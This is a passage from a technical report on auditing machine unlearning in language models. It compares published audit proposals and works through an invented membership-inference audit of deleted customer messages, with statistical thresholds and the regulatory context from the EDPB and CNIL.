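### How published proposals compare

Gulati and Wunder say an audit should treat six questions separately. Three concern the model and match the membership, targeted-shift and performance checks described earlier. The other three are whether someone can tell which records the company deleted, how well the detector performs, and what access it needs. An unlearning method passes if the models from every training run pass, and fails if they all fail. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive. If exact retraining fails the membership check, the audit gives no verdict on the method.

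The table above adds a test at a low false-positive rate, which their pass criteria lack. They acknowledge that their fixed tolerances and single attack score cannot replace other attacks, including ones adapted to the unlearning method.

Khan and colleagues focus on errors that make the test meaningless. A benchmark they examined, MMBench, has 4,377 rows but only 1,175 different questions, so a random split puts about half of the forget-set questions in the retain set as well. They recommend removing duplicates, checking the scoring code on answers known to be right or wrong, and including the original model as a "do-nothing" comparison.

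Their results also show why anyone claiming that an unlearned model resembles a retrained one has to specify the measures used. Of 170 unlearned models that still worked well, 132 were closer than the original model to the retrained model's accuracy on the forget and retain sets, but 159 were farther than the original from the retrained model in their internal activations. A membership attack could not replace the comparison either. Across all the unlearned models, the attack's advantage had a correlation of only −0.14 with distance from the retrained model's accuracy, and the 95% interval included zero.

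Khan and colleagues trained models on questions with the answer options in several orders. On one benchmark, the unlearned models got 25% of the apparently forgotten questions right in every reordered version, compared with 6% for the retrained model. An auditor who used only the original order would have missed this. Lizzo and Heck similarly recommend that testers list, with every forgetting claim, the ways they tried to reach the information.

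Khan and colleagues describe another proposal, ULTRA, as a certification that combines several requirements and uses the worst result, so a good score on one cannot offset a bad score on another. They prefer to report each measure separately without issuing a certificate, and they say their audit does not test legal compliance.

Tiwary and colleagues aim for the opposite result with their auditability score, an AUC near 1 between the forget set and the retain set. They add their gap-widening training only to methods that score below 0.95, and it raised three methods' scores by more than 0.30. In the table above, a score produced this way supports only the first wording, that the company acted on the request.

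### The first test: a good AUC and a failed claim

Suppose the company now wants to say that nobody can use its model to identify any of the 1,000 deleted messages, and hires an auditor to check. Before fine-tuning, the company set aside enough messages to match each deleted one with ten held-out ones, 10,000 in total. The auditor needs copies of the deleted messages, so the test must finish before the company's deadline for erasing them. The numbers in this example are invented.

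The auditor prepares the test as follows:

1. **Comparison.** The auditor removes duplicates and confirms that a classifier given only the text cannot tell deleted messages from held-out ones.
2. **Attack.** The auditor fine-tunes 128 reference models, each on the retain set and a random 1,000 of the 11,000 messages, and then has each model unlearn its 1,000. About 116 models never train on any given message, enough to estimate the mean and spread of its "out" scores. The other 12 or so show in which direction unlearning leaves a trace.
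3. **Threshold.** The auditor sets an FPR of 0.1%, which means flagging scores more than 3.09 standard deviations from the "out" mean in that direction. Chance alone should flag about one deleted message and ten held-out ones.
4. **Decision rule.** The auditor will report a leak if the attack flags five or more deleted messages. Without a leak, this would happen about 0.4% of the time.
5. **Controls.** In practice runs that leave some deleted messages out of the unlearning step, the attack flags 60% of those messages. The test would therefore detect 11 or more such messages at least 95% of the time.

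The auditor then attacks the released model once and gets an AUC of 0.503, with a 95% interval from 0.484 to 0.522. The model still predicts ordinary text well, and its loss on the forget set has moved most of the way to a retrained model's loss. On these figures, the model would meet all of Gulati and Wunder's thresholds.

But the attack flags 12 deleted messages and 10 held-out ones. The held-out count matches the planned FPR, and at that rate chance would produce about one flag among the deleted messages. If the 22 flags were spread at random over the 11,000 messages, the probability of 12 or more landing on deleted messages would be less than one in ten million. The attack flags deleted messages at about 12 times the rate of held-out ones, with a 95% range of roughly 5 to 30 times.

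The auditor checks two other explanations for the 12 flagged messages. If the deleted messages were just unusual, the attack would also flag too many of them in models that never trained on them. Across five such models, it flags six in total, where chance would produce five. The 12 messages also come from different customers and share no text, so they are not one leak counted several times.

The company's claim therefore fails. About 11 of the flags are probably real, though the auditor cannot say which one is the likely false alarm. Four messages also pass 3.89, the Bonferroni threshold for 1,000 messages. If the normal curve holds that far into the tail, the auditor can identify those four as exposed.

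### The second test: what the auditor can sign

The company changes the unlearning procedure for the whole forget set, because more unlearning on just the 12 flagged messages might leave others exposed whose scores were slightly below the threshold. It returns to the original model, groups the messages by how strongly the model memorized them, and unlearns each group in separate batches. The auditor trains new reference models with the changed procedure, because the old ones no longer show how a model behaves on an unlearned message.

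| | First model | Repaired model |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.503 | 0.498 |
| Deleted messages flagged | 12 of 1,000 | 1 of 1,000 |
| Held-out messages flagged | 10 of 10,000 | 9 of 10,000 |

The AUC has changed by only half its standard error, so it would not have revealed the leak or the repair. At the strict threshold, the attack now flags one deleted message, the number expected by chance.

The attack flagged one of the 1,000 deleted messages, but its true rate could be higher than 0.1%. If the true rate were 0.47%, the attack would still flag one message or none 5% of the time. At 95% confidence, the auditor therefore cannot rule out that the attack can identify up to about 0.5% of the deleted messages, or five of the 1,000.

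This limit applies only to what the attack can identify, and the model may retain more. Suppose unlearning left traces so faint that the attack would flag each affected message only 10% of the time. If about 35 such messages remained, there would still be about a 5% chance that the attack flagged no more than one deleted message.

The auditor may sign this sentence: "At a threshold that flagged 9 of 10,000 matched held-out messages, our per-record attack flagged 1 of the 1,000 deleted messages, and with 95% confidence it would identify no more than about 0.5% of them."

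The auditor may not sign "no deleted message was identifiable", because the attack flagged one and the auditor cannot prove that it was a false alarm. The report must also mention the failed first test, because a company that submits five equally leaky models to a test with 95% power has a 23% chance that at least one will pass.

The auditor can report the result and the access the attack required, but a regulator has to decide whether the model is anonymous under the EDPB's opinion. Five customers in 1,000 is hard to reconcile with the opinion's requirement that the likelihood be insignificant for every person. But an outsider would need the message itself, the company's training details and 128 fine-tuning runs to repeat the attack, and a regulator might decide that nobody is reasonably likely to go to that trouble.

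### What the report must disclose

The EDPB's list of who, when, how and with what results is a good start, but it isn't detailed enough for someone to check the auditor's sentence. The report should also give:

- the exact claim and the version of the model, with any output filters that were active during the test;
- the auditor's access, and any financial or other ties to the company;
- the number of deleted and held-out messages, how the company chose the held-out ones, and how the auditor checked the match;
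- the attack, the number of reference models, and when and how the auditor set the threshold;
- the number of flags in each group, the confidence limits and the AUC;
- the results on the original model and on models that never trained on the forget set, the detection limit, and any loss of performance;
- every earlier attempt, including failed tests and repairs;
- the attacks, languages and kinds of further training that the auditor did not test.

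The model version matters because routine training also changes the result, so a report on one version is weak evidence about the next. When Gulati and Wunder gave exactly retrained models some of this training, the rise in loss on the forget set shrank by 9% on ArxivMIA and 5% on BookMIA.

### What a company can claim if it cannot afford to retrain

An audit needs retraining only for a representative set of deletions, not for every request. Gulati and Wunder say that an audit without even these retrained controls cannot provide the same level of evidence.

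The company can still compare the deleted messages with held-out ones from the same pool, using an attack that needs no reference models, such as quantile regression. It can also measure that attack's detection limit with a practice run that leaves 20 of the deleted messages out of the unlearning step, since this only requires repeating that step on the original model. If the attack detects nothing, the company can report that it did not separate the deleted messages from the held-out ones on average, or give an upper limit on the share of deleted messages it identifies. The company has no basis for claiming that the model behaves like a retrained one, and without suitable held-out messages the test is inconclusive.

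CNIL accepts that the cost of retraining can affect what a company owes a person whose data it trained on. In one of its examples, a public figure asks to be erased from a large language model trained on many public sources, and the developer can in principle refuse because retraining would cost so much. In another, an insurance model reveals the financial settlement of someone's claim, and the company has to propose a solution. CNIL adds that if unlearning techniques improve, companies may have to grant requests they can refuse today.

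When retraining would be disproportionate, CNIL recommends filtering the system's outputs. It prefers using general rules to detect and mask personal data over keeping a blacklist of people who have objected. A blacklist changes the distribution of outputs, which could help a membership attack identify those people. A company that relies on a filter can say that its service blocks the information, but not that the model has forgotten it.

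When someone asks what data a company holds about them and the company cannot rule out memorization, CNIL recommends saying that the model may have memorized some of their data. The company could answer a deletion request in the same way: "We have erased your messages from our files and changed the model to reduce their influence. Our test did not detect a leak, but we cannot rule out that the model still retains some of what you wrote."
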